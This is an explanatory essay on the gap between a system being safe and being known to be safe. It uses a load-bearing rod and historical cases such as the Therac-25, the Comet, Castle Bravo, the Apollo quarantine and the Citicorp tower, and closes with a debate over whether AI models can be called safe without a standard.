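# Being Safe and Being Known to Be Safe: What Ignorance Does and Does Not Show

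## What is the difference between being safe and being known to be safe?

A system is safe if it is unlikely to cause serious harm in the use that people make of it. It is known to be safe if, in addition, somebody has good grounds for believing so. In everyday speech, people switch between the two ideas because "is it safe?" and "do we know that it is safe?" usually have the same answer, but the answers can differ. For example, whether a steel rod will hold up a shelf depends on the steel, the thickness of the rod, the weight on the shelf and the temperature of the room. A load test would show the owner whether the rod is strong enough, but it would not make the rod stronger. A rod that would have passed holds its load just as well if nobody tests it, and one with a crack inside is weak from the day it leaves the mill, whatever its owner believes.

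The metal rod example comes from Manheim's 2023 forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, which started a dispute over whether anyone can talk about safety without a standard to measure it against.

### Safe for what, and how safe?

Makers rate a rod for a certain weight, duration and temperature range, and a rod that is acceptable in one temperature range can be unacceptable in another. "The rod is safe" is therefore an incomplete statement. A system is safe for a stated use, with respect to a stated harm, if the chance that it causes that harm in that use is below a stated threshold. For example, a complete statement would be that this rod, carrying at most 200 kilograms indoors for ten years, has a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking and dropping its load.

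If that claim omits the use, an inspector checking it does not know how much weight to hang on the rod. If it omits the harm, she may test for breakage while the buyer worries about electric shocks. If it omits the threshold, no result could count against it, since every rod has some chance of breaking. But if a buyer takes "safe" to mean "cannot break", every rod fails. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC warn about this reading in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards. They advise replacing the word wherever possible with the actual objective, so that a "safe floor-covering" becomes a "slip resistant" one. They also want drafters to consider foreseeable misuse along with intended use. If children will predictably swing on the rod, a claim that covers only shelves is incomplete.

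The system is the easiest part of a safety claim to leave vague. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) describes a car that uses AI for adaptive cruise control and has a separate collision-avoidance function, which could run on radar and simple rules. If the AI misjudges the traffic, the separate function intervenes, so the car becomes less pleasant to drive but the mistake need not hurt anyone. An engineer may therefore be able to establish that the car is safe with no prospect of establishing that the AI is.

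People choose the threshold for tolerable risk. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", and they tie what is tolerable to the current values of society. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety in a similar way and insists on asking to whom a risk is acceptable. People can choose the threshold badly, but once they have chosen it, they do not also choose whether the rod's chance of breaking is below it.

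### Chance, credence and epistemic uncertainty

"Chance" needs a definition because people use the language of probability for several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes a physical concept, which applies to things in the world regardless of what anyone thinks, from a person's degree of confidence. Chance is the physical concept, meaning how often, or how readily, an event happens given the physical facts of the system. Credence is a person's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, given that person's evidence. The entry also lists a third concept, the support that evidence lends to a claim, which a sensible person's credence will follow. Two people can have different credences about the same rod, and both credences can change without any change in the rod.

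Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) give a worked example that fits the rod in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. A structure fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Strength averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and both follow a bell curve. The margin, strength minus load, therefore averages 30 with a standard deviation of √(10² + 4²), or about 10.8. Zero is nearly 2.8 standard deviations below that average, so the chance of failure is about 0.27%, or 1 in 370. Such a rod is safe if the threshold is 1 in 100, but not if it is 1 in 1,000.

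The calculation takes the averages and spreads as given, but an engineer has to estimate them from samples. If the true average strength were 45, the same formula would give a chance of failure of about 1 in 100, and if it were 55, about 1 in 1,700. An engineer who cannot tell from the measurements whether the average is 45 or 55 does not know whether the rods meet a threshold of 1 in 1,000. This is called epistemic uncertainty. It comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. Li and colleagues attribute it to the observer, but they treat aleatory uncertainty, the engineers' term for variation in loads and materials, as a property of the structure.

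The line between chance and ignorance depends on which system the claim is about. The figure of 0.27% describes a rod picked at random from the batch, but each rod has its own strength. If that strength is 30, about one load in 160 will exceed it; if it is 50, practically none will. So part of what counts as chance for the batch is, for the single rod on the owner's wall, a strength that nobody has measured yet.

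### Knowledge belongs to someone

A person knows that the rod is safe only if they believe it, the belief is true, and their grounds for it are good enough. This is close to the traditional account of knowledge as justified true belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out and then qualifies. Something can be true without anyone knowing it. For example, a coin that somebody flips and never looks at may have landed heads. Someone who calls "heads" on no particular basis and is right has made a lucky guess, and so has a shopper who grabs the cheapest rod and happens to get a sound one.

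A belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara imagined people on a hot day who mistake a mirage for water, walk to the spot, and find water there under a rock. They had a reason to believe there was water, and they were right, but they did not know it. Similarly, an inspector whose gauge is stuck on "pass" may test a sound rod and correctly believe it is sound, but she would have got the same reading from a cracked one. Philosophers have not agreed on an analysis of knowledge that handles all such cases. In practice, though, the grounds for a safety claim have to depend on the actual condition of the system. Engineers often set out such grounds in a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence.

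Philosophers write claims about knowledge as "S knows that P", where S is the person who knows, but talk of safety tends to leave out S. An engineer who has load-tested the rod may know it is safe when a regulator with only a brochure does not. Habli describes the same gap for general-purpose AI, where organizations that deploy a model often lack the access to the model and its data needed to judge how likely harm is. The engineer can pass on her knowledge by sending the regulator the test report, if the regulator has reason to trust it. But if the report sits unread while the manager who approves the rod relies on the brand's reputation, then the firm has evidence that the manager's belief isn't based on.

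### The four combinations

Take one person, the owner of the shelf, and one finished claim about the rod. There are four possibilities.

| | The owner knows | The owner does not know |
|---|---|---|
| The rod is safe | Safe and known: the rod is sound, and she has load-tested it properly | Safe and not known: the rod is sound, and she has never tested it |
| The rod is unsafe | Unsafe and known: the rod has a crack, and she has found it | Unsafe and not known: the rod has a crack, and she has never looked for one |

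The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) has an example for the top right cell. Someone who does not know whether the grass snake is poisonous is uncertain but runs no risk of poisoning, because the species has no poison. The right-hand column also includes people who feel sure. An owner convinced that her cracked rod is sound belongs in the bottom right cell, along with the owner who has no opinion.

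An owner in the right-hand column cannot tell from her own observations which of its two cells she is in. Suppose she has two rods, one sound and one with an internal crack, and has only checked that each looks smooth and can hold a coat. Whatever she may conclude from this about the first rod, she may also conclude about the second, because she has observed no difference between them. Evidence that a sound rod and a cracked rod were equally likely to produce leaves her degree of belief unchanged.

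More evidence of the same sort may not help either. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this for a simple case. A hidden coin flip fixes the result at one location. All the observations come from a second location, where the results are fair coin flips whatever the hidden one was. A million such observations leave the uncertainty about the hidden flip at one bit, where it started, while a single observation at the first location removes it. The owner who hangs a coat on the rod every day is in much the same position if the crack matters only under 100 kilograms. Young also works out a mixed case, in which a small share of the observations comes from the informative location. The number of observations needed then grows in proportion to one divided by that share. If the shelf carries a heavy load one day in a thousand, the owner needs roughly a thousand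 days before her experience means much. Researchers in machine learning commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young's result shows that this definition needs to specify data of the right kind.

A person who does not know whether the rod is sound need not think both possibilities equally likely. If the maker has a good record, a credence of 0.95 that the rod is sound may be reasonable and still fall short of knowledge. But the maker's record supports that credence, and the owner's ignorance adds no further support.

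Under some official definitions, nothing can fall in the top right cell. The US rule on food additives, reproduced in eCFR's *Food Additives*, defines safety as "a reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that a substance is not harmful in its intended use. Read literally, this makes a harmless substance not safe if nobody has studied it, and a harmful substance safe for as long as scientists are reasonably certain it is harmless. The wording suits a regulator, who has to decide what to allow and can only go by what scientists are able to establish, but it is less suited to describing the substance itself. The IEC's vocabulary entry on electrical energy storage does not mention anyone's certainty. It says a system is in a safe state if no conditions can occur that might lead to intolerable risk. ISO/IEC use both approaches. Their formal definition mentions only risk, but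 their advice on usage describes safety as protection from "recognized hazards", which would not include a hazard that nobody has recognized.

Some also object in principle to distinguishing between being safe and being known to be safe. Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, holds that a strictly objective concept of safety is unattainable because every evaluation of risk is an estimate, and Habli denies that risk is an objective truth for people to discover and calculate. But estimates can be wrong, and a wrong estimate of the rod's strength seems to be wrong about the rod itself.

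### Luck, and two mistaken inferences

Safety is also different from the outcome. Suppose a cracked rod has a 5% chance each year of dropping its load on the armchair below. The chance that it gets through ten years without doing so is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, even though the shelf is dangerous throughout. Safe rods can also break. Among a million rods that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking, about a hundred will break, and those breakages do not show that the rods missed a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

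Whether someone has good grounds for a belief is also separate from whether the belief is true. An inspector who signs the certificate without running the test has no grounds for doing so, even if the rod is sound and the shelf never falls. A colleague who tested carefully may have had excellent grounds even though her rod later broke.

Two familiar inferences are "nobody has shown that it is dangerous, so it is safe" and "nobody has shown that it is safe, so it is dangerous". Both premises can be true of the same untested rod at the same time. If both inferences were valid, the rod would be both safe and dangerous, so at least one must be invalid. In fact both are invalid, because each draws a conclusion about the rod from a premise about what people have shown.

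Caution is different from the second inference, though the two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk discusses an aircraft engine that may or may not have a serious defect. Delaying the flight is the better course, even if the engine later turns out to be in good shape. Whoever delays it acts as if the engine were defective, but she doesn't have to believe that it is, and she would be wrong to announce that it is.

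The first inference also has a valid version. If we add the premise that somebody would have found out by now if the rod were dangerous, the conclusion follows. But that premise is a claim about who has looked and how, and it is false for a rod that has only ever held a coat.

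## Which systems were safe or unsafe without anyone knowing?

The owner of the shelf is invented, but engineers, hospital physicists and government officials have been in her position with real systems. In the cases below, someone later learned enough to compare how safe a system was with how safe people had believed it to be. Engineers have changed their minds twice about the last case, a New York skyscraper, and may do so again.

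### The Therac-20 and the Therac-25

Linear accelerators treat tumors with a beam of electrons or, for deeper tissue, with X-rays made from that beam. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) developed the Therac-20 with a French company and later the Therac-25 alone. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the history of both machines from regulators' files, letters and lawsuits. X-ray treatment needs a beam current about 100 times greater than electron treatment, because the equipment that shapes the X-rays absorbs so much of the beam. A turntable moves the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. If the machine fires at X-ray strength while the turntable is in the electron position, the patient receives a massive overdose.

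The Therac-20's makers built it around an older machine that worked without a computer. They kept that machine's protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, devices that physically stop the beam when something is out of place. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to make the same checks.

Both machines' software contained the same programming error. An operator on the Therac-25 might type "x" for X-rays by mistake, then move the cursor back up to change it to "e" for electrons. The program would already have started setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it checked for changes only during the first part of that time. If she made the correction just after the checking stopped, one part of the software moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The program does not seem to have compared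 the turntable position with the beam settings.

AECL believed that an overdose from its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine was practically impossible. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion without justifying the figure. The company's quality assurance manager once told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when pressed, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. After a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose in July 1985, AECL could not reproduce the fault, but it blamed a switch, redesigned it, and announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer.

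That number affected what other people believed. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns on her hip. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out an overdose because of the claimed improvement. AECL wrote to the hospital that no machine malfunction could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. By the date of AECL's letter, the Therac-25 had already overdosed patients in Georgia and Ontario.

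A cancer center in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years before two accidents there revealed that the machine was unsafe. On March 21, 1986, an operator who had become a fast typist corrected an "x" to an "e" and turned on the beam. The machine stopped, and the console displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one she had requested, so she pressed the key to proceed. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the treatment. Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction, and one of them reportedly said that it could not overdose anyone. The center put it back into service on April 7. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

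The center's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator to repeat what she had done until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. They found that the error depended on how fast she edited the prescription. An AECL engineer who tried the next day could not reproduce the malfunction until Hager told him to type faster. At the engineer's original speed, the machine would have behaved the same with or without the error.

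After hearing about Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the same problem in the Therac-20 he used for teaching and found it after two months. Ever since the staff got the machine, they had been puzzled that it blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class arrived, sometimes three times a week, and then ran without trouble for months. Borger worked out that beginners edited the prescription in unusual ways and that some of these sequences set off the error. Leveson and Turner explain that the protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on each time. The Therac-20 was safe despite a fault that nobody knew it had, and the blown fuses and tripped breakers were the only sign of it.

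Users of the Therac-20 had grounds for trusting it, because an interlock stops the beam whatever the reason for the mismatch. They did not know that the interlocks were making up for a software error. AECL reused some of the Therac-20's routines in the Therac-25, which lacked those interlocks. The software's harmless past was little evidence of how it would behave there, since hardware had been preventing the harm. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety "is a quality of the system in which the software is used", not of the software itself. They count six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 across the eleven Therac-25s that AECL installed. AECL recalled the machines in 1987 and added hardware safeguards.

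### The Comet

AECL's engineers had left software errors out of their analysis, but De Havilland, the British maker of the Comet jet airliner, did test for metal fatigue, the problem that destroyed its aircraft. Fatigue is cracking caused by many repetitions of a load that the metal would easily bear once. The Comet flew high enough to need a pressurized cabin, so each flight stretched the cabin's skin and then let it relax. Engineers had known about fatigue for over a century. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* dates the first article on the subject to 1837, and adds that engineers in the Comet's day still lacked good ways to analyze and test a design for it.

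De Havilland first relied on the cabin's strength. British rules required a cabin to withstand twice the pressure difference of normal flight, and according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYP, Sunday 10 January 1954*, the company designed for 2.5 times. It expected that a cabin with this much extra strength would also resist fatigue for its working life. The company later grew concerned about fatigue and tested for it directly. According to a letter in *Readers letters*, from the magazine of Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers, De Havilland applied 16,000 cycles of normal flight pressure to a front section of the cabin. The section survived, and the company was satisfied that fatigue would not be a problem.

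But the engineers had used the same section for earlier strength tests. They had pressurized it to between P and 2P about 30 times, and to slightly more than P another 2,000 times. Stress in a pressurized cabin concentrates around windows and other openings. The high pressures stretched the metal at these points a little beyond its elastic limit. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed the stretched spots, so an ordinary flight load then pulled on them less than it would have in a new cabin. The strength tests had made the section more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft that carried passengers.

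On January 10, 1954, a Comet broke up near the island of Elba after 1,290 pressurized flights. Comets returned to service before anyone had found the cause, and in April a second one crashed near Naples after about 900 such flights. De Havilland's test section had lasted through more than 12 times as many pressurizations as the first aircraft and nearly 18 times as many as the second.

Investigators put a whole Comet that had already been in service into a water tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. Water compresses much less than air, which made the test much safer to run, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's page *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including the real ones.

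Even this result, from a cabin without de Havilland's special history, would have been too optimistic a forecast for the Naples aircraft. Press Association's *Comet Inquiry*, a news report from November 1954, says the government scientist Percy Walker agreed that the cabin in the tank had lasted at least the equivalent of 9,000 flying hours. The aircraft lost near Naples had flown about 2,700. Taking all the known failures into account, Walker thought the cabins' total life would be "very short indeed". Aircraft built to one design can differ a great deal in how long they last, and a test of a single specimen cannot show how much.

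The court of inquiry attributed the Elba crash to fatigue of the pressure cabin. The minister responsible told Parliament that the court could not definitely say what caused the Naples crash, because the wreckage could not be salvaged (Hansard, 1955). The court also held that, given what engineers knew at the time, de Havilland was not to blame for thinking its strength test gave enough assurance against fatigue. If that is right, the company's belief was reasonable but false, and its passengers were in as much danger as if the manufacturer had been careless. British rules later required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

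### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test named Castle Bravo. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, where one megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. Sources differ slightly on the yield that was expected. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives five to six megatons, while *66 years ago*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb, gives six to seven. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site on the history of nuclear weapons, gives a best guess of six and an estimated range of four to eight.

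The designers had made a wrong assumption about the fuel. Earlier American hydrogen bombs had used liquid fuel, but this one used a solid, lithium deuteride, which combines lithium with a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, which fuses with the deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. Nearly all the rest was lithium-7, which the designers assumed would not take part. But the fast neutrons inside an exploding hydrogen bomb also break up lithium-7, which yields tritium and another neutron, so the bomb had much more fuel than the designers had counted on.

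Given the fuel in the device, the chance of a yield well above eight megatons was close to one before detonation, but the designers must have had very low credence in a yield almost twice the top of their range. They acknowledged some uncertainty by giving a range, but they based it on a calculation that treated lithium-7 as inert, so it covered only the errors that could arise within that calculation.

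The explosion revealed the mistake. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But the bomb went off seven feet above the ground, and at that height the predicted six-megaton explosion would also have produced heavy fallout. We therefore can't tell from the difference in yield how many of these people would have escaped harm if the prediction had been right.

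### The Apollo quarantine

The planners of the Moon landings were aware that they did not know whether the Moon was safe. Carter's *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (2001) recounts that in 1962 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of a remote possibility that returning astronauts would bring back organisms that could destroy life on Earth. According to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a scientific committee then asked for lunar material to be quarantined until biologists could establish that it contained nothing dangerous. NASA built a laboratory in Houston for this. Darling's *Lunar Receiving Laboratory* says that under the laboratory's rules, astronauts spent at least three weeks in isolation, and scientists first examined the samples behind biological barriers.

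No one ever found evidence of lunar life. Biologists searched core samples from the first landing for organisms or their remains. They also mixed several hundred grams of dust and rock chips and tested the mixture on a range of living things to see whether it would poison or infect them. NASA scientists exposed 35 species of plants to material from Apollo 11 and 12, and the agency came to believe that the lunar surface had always been sterile. Early in 1970, the committee responsible for the quarantine reviewed these results and the missions' findings about conditions on the Moon. Apollo Explorer reports that the committee recommended ending the isolation of crews but continuing biological tests of the samples. The quarantine ended after Apollo 14.

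As far as anyone has found, the samples had been free of dangerous organisms from the start. Nobody had to believe they were dangerous to quarantine them, just as nobody has to believe a doubtful engine will fail to delay a flight. Sagan himself had called the danger remote.

The harmless outcome is good evidence that the Moon dust was safe, but much weaker evidence that the laboratory could have contained a dangerous microbe. On July 25, 1969, a film magazine that Buzz Aldrin had dropped on the Moon left black dust all over the hand of a technician who was already in quarantine. A glove ruptured on August 1 and sent two more technicians into isolation, and on August 5 a leak in a sterilizing chamber exposed another four, according to Apollo Explorer. The first barrier had failed at least twice within a week. *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not*, a news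 article on research in the history journal *Isis*, reports that the measures might have been largely for show. A dangerous microbe in the dust might have escaped, but the laboratory's ability to contain one was never tested because the dust apparently carried none.

### The Citicorp tower

When the 59-story Citicorp tower opened in Manhattan in 1977, its engineers thought it was safe. A church owned one corner of the site, so the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, raised the tower on four nine-story columns, one at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. Inside the walls, large V-shaped braces carry the wind load down to the columns. LeMessurier had checked the braces against winds that hit a face of the building head-on, the only case the city's building code required.

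Morgenstern (1995), in *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis*, tells what happened next, mostly from interviews with LeMessurier. In June 1978, after a student telephoned him with questions about the columns, LeMessurier calculated that a wind blowing diagonally at a corner would increase the strain in half of the braces by 40%. A few weeks earlier, he had learned that the builders had bolted the joints of the braces, although he had specified welds.

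A 40% increase in the wind's pull had a much larger effect on the bolts. The wind pulls a joint apart while the building's weight presses it together, and the bolts hold only the difference. Suppose the wind pulls with 100 units and the weight presses with 75, so the bolts hold 25. If the pull rises to 140, the bolts must hold 65, which is 160% more. This was the increase LeMessurier found. His team had also classified the braces in a way that exempted them from the usual safety factor for columns, so there were too few bolts.

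LeMessurier took his calculations to Alan Davenport, whose laboratory in Ontario had tested a model of the tower in a wind tunnel, and learned that the real increase could exceed 40%. He then checked the building joint by joint and found that the weakest was on the thirtieth floor. He calculated that each year there was a 1 in 16 chance of a storm strong enough to tear that joint apart and bring down the tower. A 410-ton concrete block near the top, which slid back and forth to reduce swaying, would lower the chance of collapse to 1 in 55, but it needed electricity that a storm might cut off. Welders spent the following weeks covering the joints with steel plates at night while tenants used the building by day. The public didn't learn of the danger or the repairs until Morgenstern's article appeared 17 years later.

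For another two decades, engineering teachers used the story as an example of a hidden danger that an honest man had found in time. Then Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019), in *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section and Mid-Side Base*, checked the claim about diagonal winds. They used wind-tunnel pressure data from a square tower of similar proportions, recorded at 500 points 1,000 times a second, to calculate the forces on a structure like Citicorp's at every instant. Diagonal winds were less demanding than head-on winds. The forces that tend to topple the building were about 20% lower along the wind and 50% lower across it. The braces they examined used between 72% and 82% of their capacity in a head-on wind and between 53% and 61% in a diagonal one.

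Duthinh concluded in *Blown Away*, an article for NIST, the US standards institute where he worked, that if the tower had been strong enough for head-on winds, it would also have been strong enough for diagonal ones, whether its joints were bolted or welded. The repairs would then have been unnecessary.

The 2019 study used data for a different building in open country. Duthinh later obtained figures from the original wind-tunnel tests, which included the surrounding buildings, and these also showed larger toppling forces from head-on winds. In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, Duthinh suggests how the alarm came about. LeMessurier seems to have treated a diagonal wind as two head-on winds, striking adjacent faces at full strength and peaking at the same moment. Added together, they would double the load on some braces and cancel out on others. Real gusts do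 not peak together at full strength on both faces, but the computers of 1978 could not track all the forces over time, so engineers had to combine them by rules of thumb.

There are reasons to be cautious about this second reversal. Duthinh himself finds it surprising that LeMessurier reached his conclusion after consulting Davenport, who had developed methods for handling random gusts. He also notes that under the current American standard, engineers apply the loads on two faces together at 75% of their separate values. By the same simple addition, that would still put 1.5 times the head-on load on the worst-placed braces.

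More importantly, Park and colleagues compared wind directions but did not test the strength of the bolts actually in the tower. They lacked complete blueprints, so they chose the sizes of the structural members themselves, using modern standards. The missing safety factor would have weakened the joints against wind from any direction, and Duthinh calls the doubling of stresses the major reason for the repairs but not the only one. Diagonal winds were probably not the special danger that LeMessurier took them for, but it remains open whether the joints were strong enough for a severe head-on wind.

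Other accounts still disagree. In *Citicorp Building*, DeCarolis says he was the student who telephoned, and that he may have drawn attention to a problem that did not exist. *Book Review*, a review of a 2025 history of the episode in the construction magazine ENR, still describes the 1 in 16 chance as a danger LeMessurier had discovered. If the reanalysis is right and the joints could withstand head-on winds, the tower was safe in the summer of 1978, even though its engineer, after consulting one of the world's leading wind experts, was convinced it was not.

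### What the cases share

In each case, people changed their minds about a system that had not changed. The Therac-25's software had the same error when an AECL engineer called an overdose impossible as it did three weeks later, when AECL measured one. Lithium-7 had always broken up under fast neutrons, and the biologists' tests did not make the lunar dust any safer. Some of the systems did change afterward, but only because people altered them, as the welders did at Citicorp.

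New knowledge about a system therefore moves it to the other column of the table, but its row changes only if the system, its use or the threshold changes. The version below omits Citicorp because its row in 1978 is still disputed.

| | People knew | Nobody knew |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The lunar samples after the biological tests, as far as anyone has found | The lunar samples when they arrived in 1969; the Therac-20, as regards its hidden software error |
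| Unsafe | The Therac-25 after Hager reproduced the overdose | The Therac-25 when AECL installed it; the Comet in its first years of service; the Castle Bravo bomb on the eve of the test |

The table has at least one example in every cell, but it doesn't show how common each kind of system is, because these examples were easy to find in hindsight. Disasters lead to inquiries, which leave records, and this is also why the space shuttle Challenger appears in so many similar collections. A dangerous machine that happened never to hurt anyone leaves no such record, and neither does a safe one that nobody tested. To estimate the proportions, someone would have to choose a sample of systems before knowing how any of them turned out, then examine each one closely enough to tell which row it belonged in.

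## Is safety a fact, or only a judgement about what we know?

When we call the Comet unsafe at a time when its makers trusted it, we assume that its safety was a fact they could be wrong about. Some people reject that assumption because they think nothing is safe or unsafe until somebody has set a standard, and others because they think risk exists only in people's minds. Finding out about a danger also often changes the danger, which makes it harder to see how safety and knowledge could be separate.

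### Does a system need a standard before it can be safe or unsafe?

David Manheim's *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, the forum post with the metal rod, is mainly about AI models. Manheim starts with how engineers check a product: they write down what it must and must not do, then verify that it meets those requirements. The check is meaningful only because the product could fail it. Machine learning models have nothing like this specification. People who probe a model for weaknesses can look for failures they already know about, but nobody has decided in advance which results would count as a pass. Manheim concludes that verifying a model's safety is meaningless without a standard. If a company releases a model without saying what it is safe for, and without verifying that it passed a relevant standard, in Manheim's words "it is an unsafe model".

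One commenter replied by imagining a car with a metal rod that meets a safety standard, and the same car and rod in a world where nobody ever wrote the standard. Most people would say the car is equally safe in both worlds. The commenter added that using the rod without a standard would still be "quite dumb". A builder without a standard has less reason to trust the rod, even though it is just as strong.

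Another commenter pointed out that there is no standard for whether a grizzly bear is safe, only advice on how to behave near one and information about what bears usually do, but it still makes sense to ask when a grizzly is dangerous. The same commenter imagined publishing a simple web page without a certificate or a statement of its safe uses. Under the rule in Manheim's post, the page would be unsafe, which seems wrong.

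I think the most damaging reply came from a commenter who asked how anyone could judge whether a standard was good enough if it made no sense to ask whether dangerous systems could pass it. The Comet's designers aimed for more cabin strength than British rules required, and the cabins still failed. People could fault those rules only because they had some idea of safety independent of them.

In the discussion, Manheim conceded to a commenter that some things are safe, and others unsafe, despite our ignorance, and suggested a longer title about which systems people can *claim* to be safe. In another reply, Manheim explained that the key point had been "about people's claims and confidence about safety".

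Manheim makes a good narrower point. If somebody calls a machine "qwrgz", nobody can agree or disagree; they can only ask what the word means. Manheim complains that people who build AI models call them safe without having said what they would call unsafe. Often they seem to mean only that nobody has convinced them that the model will hurt anyone. The commenter answered that people do share some rough criteria, since almost everyone would call a system unsafe if it killed 99% of life on Earth, even without a specification. Manheim accepted this as an informal but concrete idea of failure, and by then the two hardly disagreed.

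The original post was wrong to treat a description of failure and a check against a standard as equally necessary. A safety claim has no content without some description of failure, but it can be true without a check. The person making it just probably doesn't know that it's true. A commenter made a similar point about the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had tried and failed to get OpenAI's GPT-4 model to do dangerous things. People can recognize some kinds of danger without a written standard, so the failed attempts were at least some evidence about the model.

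Others have since made Manheim's complaint about claims more sharply. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses the AI safety field of borrowing terms such as "safety cases" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering to justify claims that nobody can verify. If the accusation is fair, we have reason to distrust those claims, but they could still be true.

The distinction between being safe and being known to be safe therefore survives this objection almost entirely. The objection does show, however, that an incomplete question can easily be mistaken for ignorance. If nobody has said what a general-purpose AI model is for, or which harms matter, then "is it safe?" has no answer yet. Somebody has to decide these things, and more research on the model will not settle them.

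### Is risk only in people's minds?

The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whose *Probability Theory* was published in 2003, held that a probability expresses what somebody knows about a thing and is never a property of the thing itself. He used the term "mind projection fallacy" for the mistake of treating one's own thoughts as features of the outside world. People make this mistake when they take something they have imagined for a real property of nature, or when they do not know what will happen and conclude that the outcome is not yet determined.

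On the view that probability describes what a person knows, a woman who says her machine has a 1% probability of containing a crack is reporting on her own knowledge. If risk is a matter of probability, and safety is low risk, then safety would seem to depend on what she knows too.

Suppose a woman buys a machine from a batch in which 1 in 100 has a cracked shaft, and she knows nothing else about it. Her credence that its shaft is cracked should be 1%, though the shaft either has a crack or doesn't. If the seller knows that its serial number comes from a bad week in which half the shafts cracked, his credence should be 50%. A mechanic who has opened the machine and seen a crack should have a credence close to 100%. All three may be reasoning correctly from what they know about the same shaft.

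The chance of an accident works in a similar way. Say that a cracked shaft has a 30% chance of breaking in a year of normal use, a sound one has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the buyer's threshold is 1 in 1,000. Before she learns anything more, her credence that the shaft will break this year should be

0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.003, or about 1 in 330.

No machine in the batch has a 1 in 330 chance of breaking. Out of every hundred machines, 99 have a hundredth of the risk her threshold allows, and one has 300 times the allowed risk. The 1 in 330 figure does describe something real about the practice of buying these machines unchecked, since a company that bought 10,000 would see about 30 break in a year.

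So Jaynes's argument supports the distinction where hazards are hidden. He warned against treating one's own ignorance as a property of the world, and the buyer would make that mistake if she called her machine slightly dangerous because she was slightly worried about it.

*The Epistemology of Technological Risk* ties the word "risk" even more closely to ignorance. If we know for certain that a factory will explode, or that it won't, we have no reason to call the explosion a risk. By the same reasoning, the mechanic who has seen the crack would no longer speak of a risk that the shaft is cracked. But she would still call the machine dangerous, and danger is what people want to avoid when they ask for a safe machine.

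### When is there a fact about the chance?

The 30% in the example is harder to defend as a fact about the shaft than the crack is. Under the coming year's loads, the shaft will either break or not, and somebody who knew the exact shape of the crack and every load in advance might be able to work out which. Jaynes similarly argued that the probability of one half can't be a property of the coin alone, because a person can learn with practice to toss a coin so that it lands the way they want.

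One answer is to treat the 30% as a frequency. The machine's stated use allows for many different years, with heavier and lighter loads, and the shaft would break in 30% of them. Jaynes accepted frequencies as facts about the world but denied that they were the same thing as probabilities. Engineers mostly treat the probability of failure as a frequency too. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, all the major kinds of technological risk analysis use probabilities that stand for an objective frequency or propensity (a physical tendency), not merely a degree of belief.

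A frequency is always relative to some group of cases, though, and it is not always clear which group to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose that 1 in 10 shafts made on the night shift have cracks, but only 1 in 500 of all shafts made from a certain supplier's steel do. The buyer's shaft was made on the night shift from that supplier's steel, and nobody has counted how many such shafts have cracks. There is no agreed rule for what her credence should now be. This is a problem only for her credence about the crack, because the shaft has a crack or lacks one whichever group she puts it in.

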